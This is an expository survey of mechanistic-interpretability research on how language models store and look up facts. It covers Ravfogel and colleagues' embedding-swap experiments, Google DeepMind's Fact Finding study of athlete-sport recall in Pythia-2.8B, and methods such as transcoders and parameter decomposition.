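Carrying the relation to the last position is the step most clearly shared across facts. A vector for "language" taken from a prompt about Japan also works for France. In Agarwal's tests, the relation also took effect before the entity for past tenses, plurals and opposites, so tasks with a rule follow the same order. The decision whether to answer is also shared, because the same features respond to films and to basketball players. The attributes that the early layers add at a name have to be specific to that name, since nothing about other people determines that Merkel's mother tongue is German. How those layers turn a name into its attributes is much less clear.

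*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) sorted the attention heads in OLMo-7B by how widely they contribute, using 160 facts with ten relations. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 233 contributed to predictions throughout the sentences, 78 mainly to the answers for particular relations, and 99 only to the answers for particular facts. About 600 played no substantial part. The 99 may be less specific than they appear, because a head that contributes to one of 17 tested facts with the same relation falls below the 10% threshold for a relation head, even if it would contribute to many untested facts.

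The fact-specific heads also changed a great deal during training, while the roles of the MLP layers were more stable. Only about 20% of these heads were the same after 838 billion tokens of training as at the end, after 2.7 trillion. Yet the model had been answering about 80% of the questions about places correctly since 104 billion tokens. Since it could evidently keep recalling facts while these heads changed, they are unlikely to have been the main store of those facts.

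Extraction relies on attention heads that serve many prompts and on specific associations stored in the heads' weights. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found seven heads that each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts. Their weights contain hundreds of associations, such as "Korean" with "Seoul". For 30% of successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked a token in the subject's name directly to the answer, as with "iPod" and "Apple". These heads would continue to raise the scores of the old answers if someone replaced only the attributes that the early MLP layers add.

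## Replacing the facts while the retrieval procedure stays fixed

Some attention heads have weights that link "iPod" directly to "Apple", which suggests that part of a large model's retrieval procedure is tied to particular facts. The swap test, which replaces only the stored facts, could check this, but researchers would first have to find everywhere a large model stores those facts. Ravfogel and colleagues avoided that problem by running the test on a one-layer transformer they had trained only on invented facts.

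### A network with 65,536 random facts

The facts concern 4,096 entities and up to 16 relations. For each relation, a random shuffle of these entities gives each subject its attribute, so no two subjects share an attribute under the same relation. The network reads a subject token and a relation token and has to predict the attribute. Because the pairings are random, this is almost a pure memorisation task. With 16 relations there are 65,536 facts, which take about 690,000 bits to write down.

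In the task Nichani and colleagues used for their theorems, each relation had its own set of attributes, so the relation alone ruled out most wrong answers. Here any entity can be the answer to any question, and the network has to use the relation to choose among the subject's 16 attributes.

The attention layer in this network averages the vectors of the two tokens. The MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Training adjusts two separate vectors for each entity. The embedding represents the entity in the input when it is the subject, and the output vector determines its score as an answer.

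### A selector that contains no facts

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that such a network can keep all its facts in the subject embeddings. In their construction, every entity has a code made of 1s and −1s. A subject's embedding lists the codes of its attributes, one block per relation, and ends with a single zero. A relation's embedding is all zeros except for the last entry, which is the relation's number.

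Suppose "capital" is relation 1 and "language" is relation 2. If Paris has the code (1, −1, 1) and French has the code (−1, −1, 1), the embeddings are:

France = (1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 0)

capital = (0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1)

The attention layer combines them into (1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 1). The MLP now has to keep the first block and erase the second. If the question asks for relation j, the MLP gives block ℓ a penalty of 2|j − ℓ|, which is 0 for the right block and at least 2 for any other. It then replaces each number v in the block with

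σ(v − penalty) − σ(−v − penalty)

where σ turns negative numbers into zero. With a penalty of 0, this returns v unchanged. With a penalty of 2, both terms are zero, so the block disappears. The MLP adds up what is left:

| Question | Block 1 after the penalty | Block 2 after the penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | (1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1), the code for Paris |
| Language of France | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, −1, 1), the code for French |

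In the last step, the network compares the sum with every entity's code. For the first question, Paris scores 3 and French scores 1.

The MLP's weights depend on how the relations are numbered, but they contain nothing about France or Paris. If someone writes the code for Lyon into the first block of France's embedding, the same MLP outputs "Lyon". Ravfogel and colleagues call this mechanism a relation-conditioned selector.

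The embedding of France is also a sum of two vectors, one for Paris as a capital and one for French as a language, each with zeros in the other's block. A trained network can use a different set of directions for each relation, instead of separate coordinates, and still add the attribute vectors.

For N subjects and R relations, the theorem says that this construction returns every fact correctly with

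d = 6R log₂ N + 1

dimensions. The factor 6 log₂ N is the length of each code. With 4,096 entities, a code has 72 numbers, so the right entity scores 72. There is a set of codes for which no wrong entity scores more than 54. Sixteen relations then need 1,153 dimensions, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. The number of neurons also grows in proportion to R log N, although this MLP needs one more layer of weights than a standard one.

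Attention heads can also do the selecting. Another version of the construction has no MLP, and each relation has its own head. The head attends to the subject only if the question contains that relation, and it copies one block of the subject's embedding. Some extraction heads in larger models similarly change how much they attend to a name depending on the relation.

### Geometric and key-value memorisation

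In a key-value memory, the weights of the MLP or attention layers hold the facts, so the embeddings can be arbitrary vectors. In geometric memorisation, training moves the embeddings so that their positions express the facts. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) contrasts the two kinds of memory and suggests that facts in a geometric memory may be harder to edit, because the network does not store them separately.

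Ravfogel and colleagues trained a second set of networks with the input embeddings frozen at random values, so these networks had to store the facts in their other weights. Networks with learned embeddings needed only 128 dimensions to memorise all the facts for any number of relations up to 16, whereas those with frozen embeddings needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. These figures are approximate because the team tried only a few sizes, such as 128, 256 and 512.

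They then varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with 8 relations, and looked for the smallest dimension that gave 95% accuracy. With learned embeddings, each doubling of the number of subjects added about the same number of dimensions, as the theorem predicts.

With frozen embeddings, the required dimension depended on the width of the MLP. It grew in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP had only 64 neurons, and as the square root of the number of subjects when the number of neurons was four times the dimension. Both results fit a key-value memory, in which the number of weights must grow in proportion to the number of facts. The number of weights in an MLP is proportional to the dimension if the width is fixed, and to the square of the dimension if the width grows with it.

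The number of bits needed to store the facts also suggests that the learned embeddings hold most of them. At 128 dimensions, the MLP has about 131,000 weights. To hold all the facts alone, it would have to store more than 5 bits per weight, which is more than any of the capacity experiments measured. The input embeddings contain about 524,000 numbers, so each would need to store only 1.3 bits.

Geometric memorisation reduces computation but not the total number of parameters. Each of the N subjects needs an embedding of about R log N numbers, so the whole table has about NR log N, the same order as an efficient key-value memory. Computation falls because a network looks up only one row of the embedding table for each token but multiplies by every weight in the MLP. The MLP in the frozen network with 512 dimensions has about 2.1 million weights, 16 times as many as the MLP in the learned network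 with 128.

### Reading and changing one fact at a time

To check whether training finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear readout for each relation, a matrix that turns a subject's embedding into the vector of its attribute, and tested it on subjects not used for fitting. Because the facts are random, a readout can work on a new subject only if that subject's embedding contains the attribute. The readouts were almost perfect when the network had enough dimensions, but no better than chance when the embeddings were frozen.

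They then used the readouts to edit single facts. For a given subject and relation, they calculated the smallest change to the subject's vector that would make the readout return a different attribute. They scored the result by

selectivity = √(A × C)

where A is how often the network's answer changed as intended, and C is how often its answers for the other relations stayed the same. A change that worked but destroyed everything else about the subject would score zero.

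Selectivity was high in all networks with enough dimensions. The scores may be slightly optimistic, because Ravfogel and colleagues varied the number of directions in each readout and reported the best result for each network. The scores still show that the MLP uses the information the readouts detect. They also show that a geometric memory can be easy to edit, at least when the facts are independent and the network has room for them.

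### The swap

For the full test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze everything except the subject embeddings and drew new random attributes for every subject and relation. They then calculated a new embedding s for each subject. This was the shortest vector that came as close as possible to satisfying

s W_r = vector of the subject's new attribute under relation r

for all the relations at once, where W_r is the readout that they had fitted to the old facts.

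With these embeddings and no further training, the network reached what Ravfogel and colleagues call "substantial accuracy" on the new facts. If the MLP had stored the old pairings of subjects and attributes, accuracy should have stayed at chance, which is 1 in 4,096. The subject embeddings are therefore D in the formula answer = A(question; D), and the rest of the network is A. Training produced this division without anyone imposing it.

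The same procedure failed on the networks that had learned with frozen embeddings, and their accuracy stayed near chance. Their embeddings had never contained the attributes, so there were no working readouts from which to calculate new embeddings. Training the subject embeddings on the new facts restored high accuracy in some of these networks, but that shows only that training can write facts into embeddings. Only the result before retraining distinguishes a general selector from a table of old facts.

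The swap relies on readouts fitted to the old facts. This is at most a minor weakness, because the readouts only describe the format in which the facts must be supplied, and an ordinary database program also needs its file in the right format. A more serious limit is that the swap only rearranges entities and relations that the network has already learned. A new city would need its own output vector, and the MLP has not learned to select the answer for a new relation.

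The test is also better at confirming a separation than at measuring how complete it is. With 16 relations and 128 dimensions, the 128 numbers in each embedding must satisfy 2,048 equations, so there is usually no exact solution. If the network gets a new fact wrong, the MLP may have kept some trace of the old facts, or the calculated embedding may be a poor fit.

### How networks with too few dimensions fail

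When an embedding has too few dimensions, the blocks have to share them. In the France example, suppose there is room for only one block, so the codes for Paris and French add up to (0, −2, 2). Paris and French then both score 4, so the selector no longer identifies the capital.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such confusions in networks with 24, 32 and 48 dimensions, far too few for 16 relations. In 78% to 84% of the errors, the network returned another attribute of the right subject, compared with 0.37% if wrong answers were random. At 48 dimensions, the network divided its probability almost evenly between the right attribute and the subject's other attributes. When it was wrong, the right attribute typically ranked third out of 4,096.

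This pattern fits a selector, which receives all of a subject's attributes together and can fail to separate them. A key-value table has a separate entry for each pair of subject and relation, so the network can find one entry without retrieving the others. When Ravfogel and colleagues compared two networks that were each right about 57% of the time, 84% of the errors were of this kind in the network with learned embeddings and 39% in the one with frozen embeddings.

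The difference is in degree, since 39% is still about a hundred times the chance rate. Interference in a key-value memory could explain it. A question about France's capital partly matches the entry for France's language, which raises the score of "French". It also partly matches the entries for all other capitals, but in this task those entries raise the score of every wrong answer by about the same amount. The highest-scoring wrong answers are therefore still the subject's other attributes. Without a control, this error pattern would not be enough to identify which kind of memory a network uses.

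Ravfogel and colleagues also note that their small networks' errors resemble the factual errors of language models, which may confuse one capital with another. But a model that confuses capitals has the right relation and the wrong subject, whereas the small networks usually get the relation wrong, which would be like answering "French" when asked for the capital of France. The paper leaves testing whether language models make errors of this kind for the same reason to future work.

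### Swapping the MLP layer instead

The MLP can also store the facts, with the retrieval procedure in the rest of the network. Garcia and colleagues tested this arrangement using a one-layer transformer and made-up facts about books and their authors. They trained an MLP layer to store the facts, froze it, and then trained the transformer to use it. To edit the facts, they replaced that layer with a new one trained on the revised facts, leaving all the other weights unchanged.

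With 10% of the facts changed, the edited model scored 0.999 out of 1 on a combined measure of new answers, unedited facts and rephrased prompts. AlphaEdit, the best of the existing editing methods tested, scored 0.550. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 2% on words that did not state facts. Replacing the layer with one whose weights were calculated instead of trained gave a score above 0.98. Dugan and colleagues earlier reported a similar swap that raised the prediction error on other words by about 3%.

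| | Ravfogel and colleagues | Garcia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the facts are | subject embeddings | MLP layer |
| How they came to be there | ordinary training | the researchers put them in a frozen layer |
| Facts replaced | all | up to 10% |
| How the new store is made | calculated from the old readouts | trained or calculated from the revised list |

In both experiments, the frozen part of the network works with new facts as long as they are in the format it already uses. Garcia and colleagues show that engineers can build a small transformer that separates facts from retrieval. The experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues replaces every fact and gives stronger evidence that training can produce this separation without engineers designing it in. The kind of layer that stores the facts can vary, since an MLP can hold the table in one network and act as the selector in another.

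### From single tokens to full names

The embedding table of a large language model is too small to be its main store of facts. GPT-3's table covers about 50,000 tokens and contains about 600 million numbers, less than 1% of the model's parameters. The table also has no row for Angela Merkel, because her name spans more than one token.

In such a model, the early layers may build what the embedding supplies in the small network. Geva and colleagues found that early MLP layers add many attributes of a subject at the last token of its name. If these attributes are in separate directions, later layers can act as the selector and pick out the one needed to answer the question. The early MLP layers would then hold the table, which fits the evidence from causal tracing. Both models of recall still need a key-value lookup, or something like it, to turn the name into the subject's attributes, so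 this account places the table earlier in the network without explaining how it works.

Ravfogel and colleagues have some evidence that linear readouts are less accurate when names have several tokens. They trained another one-layer transformer on about 184,000 sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, until it completed 99.4% of a large sample correctly. They then fitted linear readouts to the average embedding of the words in each name. For subjects left out of the fitting, the readouts identified the first word of the attribute 71% of the time. In a similar experiment where every entity was a single token, the readouts were right more than 97% of the time.

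Accuracy fell from 71% to 52% when the vectors were read after the transformer's only layer. The proposed explanation is that training teaches the layer to predict the next word after the name, which is usually not the attribute. A one-layer model of this kind therefore does not show the gradual build-up of attributes seen in larger models.

To get evidence about larger models, they fitted linear readouts at different layers of five pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. These readouts predict the output vector of the attribute's first token directly, whereas the linear maps by Hernandez and colleagues predicted a model's final vector. A random guess from the whole vocabulary would almost never give the right token, but in Qwen3-14B the readout at the best layer did so for 66% of held-out facts about people and 46% of those about films, with the other categories in between.

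The readouts also improved as the vectors passed through the network. For people, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.44 for the starting vectors to 0.69 at the best layer, averaged over the five models. This measure is 1 if the right token always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The increase fits the idea that the layers add attributes to the name.

These results are harder to interpret than those for random facts, because real attributes can often be guessed. A readout could infer that Merkel speaks German from the form of her name or from her nationality, without finding a stored fact about her language. The score of 0.44 for the starting vectors suggests that the names alone provide a good deal of information about the attributes.

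Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, using only facts that each model knew. The readouts were right 53% to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. They were right about 85% of the time on the languages a person speaks, but only 30% and 35% of the time on places of birth in the two Llama models. Birthplaces are harder to guess, but there are also more of them to tell apart, so this gap does not show how much of the success comes from guessing.

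The evidence from pretrained models is only correlational, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that an entity's attributes can be read from the model's representation of its name, but not that the later layers would return new attributes put in their place. Hernandez and colleagues came closer to a causal test in GPT-J, where changing one attribute in an entity representation often changed the answer. A full swap would replace all the attributes of many entities at once while keeping the later layers frozen.

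## Why fact lookup has resisted explanation

Earlier layers have to add "basketball" at Michael Jordan's name before later layers can read it there. In *Fact Finding*, the series of Google DeepMind posts that also defined pure memorisation, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how the earlier layers do this. After six or seven months of full-time work, they had found which layers perform one kind of lookup and had ruled out the simplest explanations of how those layers work. They then largely gave up on a full explanation and argued that one may not exist.

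### Isolating the lookup

The team studied how Pythia-2.8B, a model with 32 layers, looks up the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave one example about golf and then a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Names suit this study because a first or last name alone rarely identifies a person. The name "Adam", for example, doesn't distinguish the economist Adam Smith from the actor Adam Driver.

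The 1,500 athletes come from a larger list, narrowed to those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The model may still have guessed some of their sports by luck. If it guessed at random for 1,000 athletes, it would be right about 333 times, although the threshold should exclude many of these lucky guesses.

Google DeepMind then removed parts of the model step by step and checked how often the rest still identified the right sport:

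| What remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full model | 100%, because of how the team chose the athletes |
| The same, with a fixed linear readout in place of everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| Only the name as input, and no attention from layer 2 on | up to 94% |
| The same, but stopping after layer 6 | 85% |

The readout comes from the weights of a single attention head in layer 16, which normally copies the sport towards the answer. In the last row, the remaining stack consists of MLP layers 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons in total. For two-token names, the team could also replace the layers before the stack with two tables of vectors, one for first names and one for surnames. The stack then receives little more than the sum of two vectors, and the readout turns its output into a score for each sport. This reduced model was right 86% of the time, so most of the lookup must happen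 inside the stack.

The 1,500 facts are a tiny part of what these layers could store. Each fact is a choice among three sports and contains at most 1.6 bits, so together they contain at most about 2,400 bits. The five layers have about 256 million weights, enough to store about 500 million bits at 2 bits per weight. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that 1,500 facts are too few to determine what 50,000 neurons do.

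### Joining the name in one step

The lookup cannot simply add up evidence from the two parts of a name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but this is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan did. The layers have to check that both parts are present, which a single neuron can do:

activation = σ(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

Each term in the brackets is 1 if that name is present and 0 if not. The activation is 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for "Michael Smith" or "Keith Jordan". The neuron's output weights could then add every fact the model stores about Jordan. Beckmann gives a similar idealised example, in which a single MLP layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" and adds "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player".

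Using one neuron per athlete would be inefficient, so Google DeepMind considered a version in which each neuron responds to several names and each name activates its own combination of neurons. Every neuron still works directly from the tokens of the name and adds all the facts about the athlete at once. The team tested three predictions of this hypothesis.

If each neuron works directly from the tokens, the five layers don't need each other's results. The team cut the connection between each pair of layers by replacing the earlier layer's input to the later one with its average. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2, so the later layers seem to use intermediate results. But they might only depend on a fixed adjustment, such as layer 2 always doubling the surname's vector, which cutting the connection would also disrupt.

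The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts about Jordan that the model could recall, including his shirt number and his film *Space Jam*. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and measured the effect on each fact. Neurons that mattered for one fact generally did not matter for another. The only moderate correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

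This result seems to conflict with the finding of entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, where a single neuron affects several facts about Barack Obama. The difference may come from the models, since entity cells were much rarer in other model families. It may also come from the tests, since multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 is a much stronger change than setting it to its average, and the Pythia test covered only one athlete.

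For the third prediction, the team measured how much of the joining each neuron does itself. They used the quantity

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) − E(other first name, Jordan) + E(neither)

where E is an average activation. A neuron that activates only on the full name has an excess of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. One that adds 1 for each matching part has an excess of 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For neurons that directly affect the answer, the team compared the excess already present in the neuron's input with the total after its activation function. Typically, the neuron itself produced only about 23% of the total. Earlier layers had therefore done most of the joining, which contradicts the one-step hypothesis.

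### Scrambling the name before looking it up

The next hypothesis, "hash and lookup", is that the first few layers scramble each name and the later ones match the scrambled name to a sport. The scrambling would work like a hash function in computing, which turns an input into an output that looks random, so that similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

Scrambling would solve a problem that arises when a name's vector is the sum of the vectors for its parts. Suppose a neuron activates when the scores of a name's two parts add up to more than 1, and it activates for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. The four scores then total more than 2. "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" contain the same four parts, so at least one of them must also score more than 1 and wrongly activate the neuron. If the four full names had unrelated vectors instead, the neuron could respond only to the two basketball players.

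If the early layers only scramble, a linear classifier should predict an athlete's sport no better than chance until the lookup begins. The team trained a classifier on the residual stream after each layer, using 80% of the athletes, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy instead rose fairly smoothly through layers 2 to 4. It rose more sharply between layers 4 and 5, so the layers may specialise to some extent.

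The team paired every first name in their data with every surname and compared the known athletes with the other combinations. The MLP layers produced larger outputs for the known athletes' names, even in layer 1, before the stack begins. This is further evidence against pure scrambling, which would treat famous and unknown names alike.

One result supported the hypothesis. If a layer only added separate contributions from the first name and the surname, its outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would add up to the same total as its outputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". The MLP layers typically went 60% to 70% of the way towards completely breaking this pattern, significantly further than layers with random weights. But many other kinds of computation would also break it.

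The team rejected the strict version of the hypothesis but could not rule out that early layers both scramble names and begin to add the sport. They found this unsurprising because, even if the early layers only scrambled names at some point in training, further training would start to store facts in weights that would otherwise be wasted.

The researchers did find one neuron in layer 5 with a recognisable role. Given a baseball player and an athlete from another sport, its activation was higher for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Setting this activation to its average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal already in the residual stream, but it could still distinguish baseball players 83% of the time after the researchers removed the main directions associated with that signal from its input weights.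 It also activates on unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", and is only one of many contributors.

### Many weak votes

A lookup could also work even if no single neuron were reliable. In a method called bagging, many classifiers that are each only slightly better than chance vote on the answer. If 1,001 classifiers each answered a yes-or-no question correctly 55% of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.9% of the time. The neurons in a lookup might work the same way, so that only their sum gives the correct sport.

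Google DeepMind proposed this idea but did not test it. The experiment that cut connections between layers is evidence against a version where all five layers vote independently, but not against voting among the neurons of a single layer. More generally, the team found that whenever they rejected a hypothesis, they could think of several similar ones that were still possible and often harder to test.

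More complete data did not help either. The team trained small networks with one or two MLP layers to memorize randomly assigned yes-or-no labels for pairs of integers. They knew every fact the networks had to store and could generate as many examples as they liked, but they still found no meaningful intermediate steps. The small sample of facts in the Pythia study was therefore probably not the only obstacle.

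### The argument that there is nothing more to find

These failures led the team to ask what an explanation of a lookup could contain. They distinguish two kinds of feature. A microfeature describes one example, or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature applies to many examples, such as "first name is George". Their argument has four steps:

1. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps to determine the answer. If one did, it would help with unseen examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation. "Plays basketball" does apply to many athletes, but it is the answer itself.
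2. Any intermediate state amounts to a weighted list of microfeatures, with one weight for each athlete.
3. Such a list has a shorter description only if it matches some macrofeature. A neuron's activations over thousands of images may amount to "there is a vertical edge on the left". In a pure lookup, no relevant macrofeature exists, and the network doesn't need to compute irrelevant ones.
4. The intermediate states therefore mean nothing beyond these lists, and the only full explanation of the lookup is the table itself.

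Irrelevant macrofeatures can still be present. In Pythia, the macrofeature "first name is George" passes through the whole stack but doesn't help explain how the model finds an athlete's sport.

The argument resembles the one about description length, but goes further. A table of random entries has no short description, yet a network could still store it legibly, with one neuron per athlete. Nanda and colleagues accept this, but argue that nothing in training favours a legible layout over the many others that fit the data.

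The first step is true by definition, but real facts only approximately fit that definition. Even for athletes, part of a name or its cultural origin can hint at the sport. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that a model can complete a factual sentence correctly through exact recall, rules of thumb or guesswork, and that earlier studies mixed these cases together. Where a model uses rules of thumb, researchers can expect to find macrofeatures for them. But the Google DeepMind team judge that guessing from names could not come close to the model's accuracy on athletes, so most of the task must still be memorisation.

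The second step holds even for networks that generalise, so the argument depends on the third, which rules out less than it seems to. A microfeature can be an understandable intermediate state. If a neuron stands for Barack Obama, then "recognise Obama, then add the facts about him" is an explanation with a meaningful middle step, even though the neuron is useless for anyone else. Nanda and colleagues think it fairly likely that models have such a feature for each entity, but they reply that finding it wouldn't explain how the weights compute it from the tokens or use it to produce an athlete's sport.

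The conclusion also depends on what counts as an explanation. Arbitrary entries can be stored in an orderly way, much as a telephone directory lists arbitrary numbers alphabetically by name. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer only on random facts, yet a single selector worked for all of them. Garcia and colleagues give one short formula for the weights of an MLP layer that works for any table. The formula explains how the layer stores its facts, even though the facts are arbitrary.

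Nobody has found such a formula for the layers of a trained language model. In 2025, Dugan and colleagues still described how transformers store facts in MLP layers as unclear, so they built their own layers instead of examining trained ones. Trained layers also store more facts per parameter than any built by hand, so their method of packing facts must differ from the known ones.

The Google DeepMind team accept that explanations of this kind are possible but question their use. Even if the lookup resembled bagging, it is unclear what anyone could do with that knowledge. They suggest that asking why a model gives an answer may be more productive than asking how. Influence functions, for example, estimate which training examples contributed most to a particular output.

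### Which part of retrieval is hard

The facts in this study are easy to list because they fit in a table with 1,500 rows and three possible answers. The retrieval procedure is harder to describe because the five MLP layers produce an output for any pair of tokens, whether or not the pair is a name in the table. A full description would have to cover misspelled names, names shared by several people, people absent from the training data and new wordings of the question.

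A model can store a fact and still fail to answer questions about it. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues report in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* that training a model first on factual statements and then on questions often fails to produce robust recall.

Retrieving a fact involves at least three tasks: identifying the entity, selecting the right attribute and deciding whether to answer. Some of these are better understood than others.

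Selecting the attribute is the best understood part of fact lookup. In Pythia, replacing most of this process with a linear readout built from one attention head lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. In other models, researchers have located the layers where the relation takes effect and changed the answer by changing the relation.

The right answer to "Who is the president?" depends on the year, and researchers have begun to study how models select facts by date. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, searched three small models for features that carry information about the year. In Gemma 2 2B, they found 31 features that are active for any year, mostly in layers 4 to 7, as well as features for particular years. Some were tied to events, including one that responds to text about the coronavirus pandemic.

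The model normally preferred answers that matched the year named in the question over answers to the same question without a fixed date. For 2020, the difference in probability was about 5 percentage points. When Govindan and colleagues inverted the 31 general features, the preference reversed to nearly 4 points in the other direction. Inverting 31 random features left the original preference almost unchanged. The researchers say their method identifies what information moves through the model, but not why. It also does not explain how the candidate answers were stored.

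Researchers understand less about what determines whether a model answers at all. Known-entity features can make a model answer or decline, but researchers have not identified most of the neurons that compute these features. One small clue comes from Pythia, where the MLP in layer 1 hardly affects which sport the model retrieves but does affect how much the extracting heads attend to the name. The MLP seems to help these heads detect whether the name belongs to an athlete and therefore has a sport to extract.

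Identifying the entity is the least understood task. The model must first determine how many tokens belong to the name (two for "Michael Jordan", at least three for "Queen Elizabeth II"). If two famous people share a name, Nanda and colleagues guess that the model either ignores the less famous one or retrieves a combination of both, which later layers separate using the context. They did not test this, and their simplest version of the lookup covers only two-token names.

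The context before a name may also matter more than it does in this simple version. The team compared the residual stream for a token in its full text with the stream for the same token with at most nine tokens before it. Even in the first layer, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was often below 0.95, where 1 means that they point the same way. The similarity declined further over roughly the first ten layers. For athletes' names, removing the context reduced accuracy only slightly, so much of the difference probably has little to do with finding a sport.

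An explanation of how Pythia recalls facts might not apply to other models either, since the layers that matter most for recall differ between models. For example, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that recall in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B depends on both early attention and early MLP layers.

The difficulty in explaining retrieval lies mainly in how the model turns a name into its attributes, where the retrieval procedure and the stored facts use the same weights. Selection is a shared procedure that researchers can describe fairly well. Listing the facts is also harder than it sounds, because without understanding the lookup, researchers cannot be sure that they have found every fact a layer adds. They can only check how much of the model's performance the listed facts account for.

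### Leaving the lookup closed

Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early layers as a black box. Researchers already treat the embedding table this way. They study what information the vector for "Paris" contains without looking for an algorithm behind it. They could view the early layers as a larger table that gives a vector to each multi-token name, and concentrate on what these vectors represent and how later layers use them.

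This approach is best justified when the component has a narrow task. In the Pythia study, the stack produced much the same sport information from a name whatever text came before it. Nanda and colleagues also predict that most of the computation relevant to safety happens in middle and late layers. They invite others to look for practical questions that can't be answered without understanding how the lookup works internally.

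Lawrence Chan, who had worked with Neel Nanda on the study of addition modulo 113, broadly agreed in a reply to *Fact Finding*. Chan gave canary strings as an even purer example of memorisation. These are random strings that the creators of a data set include so that they can later check whether a model trained on it. Language models can often repeat them, and a random string has no general features to discover. Chan wrote that, in the worst case, a lookup that scrambles its inputs has no interpretable features inside it.

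Chan hopes that safety work does not need an explanation of fact lookup. Recognising the circuits that use the facts may be enough to detect a dangerous capability, even without knowing how the model retrieves the facts or what all of them are. This assumes that the important reasoning doesn't depend heavily on memorisation that nobody can interpret. The assumption is more plausible for planning or deception than for a capability that consists mainly of knowing many technical details. To detect that kind of capability, researchers would at least need to know which facts the model holds.

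About a year later, Nanda reviewed the project and called its results "fairly negative". Nanda still thought trying to reverse-engineer a set of stored facts had been a good idea given what was known at the start, and counted the work among the most trustworthy studies of factual recall, while admitting to bias. But the project had taken much longer than it should have, and few others had built on it. Nanda's main conclusion was that researchers should give up explaining whole networks neuron by neuron and try other approaches, such as transcoders.

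### Replacing the layer with a readable copy

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to produce the same output from the same input. It has many more neurons than the layer, but training penalises it for using many at once. This makes each neuron, called a feature, more likely to have a single clear meaning. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders. Govindan and colleagues used transcoders to find their year features.

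A transcoder could make a lookup readable by having a feature for each athlete, but the model itself might not use those features. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this problem with a layer that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. The layer needs only two neurons per number, because |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these neurons.

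Olah then included one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, in about 5% of the training examples. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once. This lowers the penalty on active features, since one feature is active instead of three. But the original layer processes this list like any other, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer had not.

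Famous names also recur often in training text. A transcoder feature for Michael Jordan might therefore reflect a stored entry in the model, or it might be a shortcut that only the transcoder uses. In the toy example, Olah could remove the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Olah doubts that an exact match would be desirable in a real model, where superposition blurs these responses.

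The features of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several later layers at once. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful* shows, in a small model with known features, that such transcoders tend to skip intermediate steps. They could therefore make a calculation with several steps look like a simple lookup. They would also be poorly suited to studying the five layers in Pythia, where the intermediate steps are what needs explaining.

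### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition avoids substitutes and divides up the model's own weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

The vector v_c determines what a piece responds to, and u_c determines what it adds to the output. Training optimizes the pieces so that only a few are needed for any one input and the rest can be removed without changing the model's answer. The formula has the same form as a linear associative memory, where each piece is one key paired with one value. If a matrix were such a memory, the method could in principle recover each key-value pair.

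Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried this on two facts in GPT-2 Small, that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. The model needed 96 pieces for the two sentences, about 1% of its full size. In the first MLP layer, two pieces were active only for parts of Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". Removing one athlete's pieces from the original model made the right sport much less likely for him and had little effect on the other athlete's.

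Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the network stores these facts. But they studied only two athletes, so it is hard to tell whether a piece stores Bryant's sport or identifies Bryant. Its early location would be consistent with either. Bryant is also unusual because "Kobe" alone is strongly associated with basketball. They had to remove pieces for both his first name and his surname to reduce the answer's probability as far as possible.

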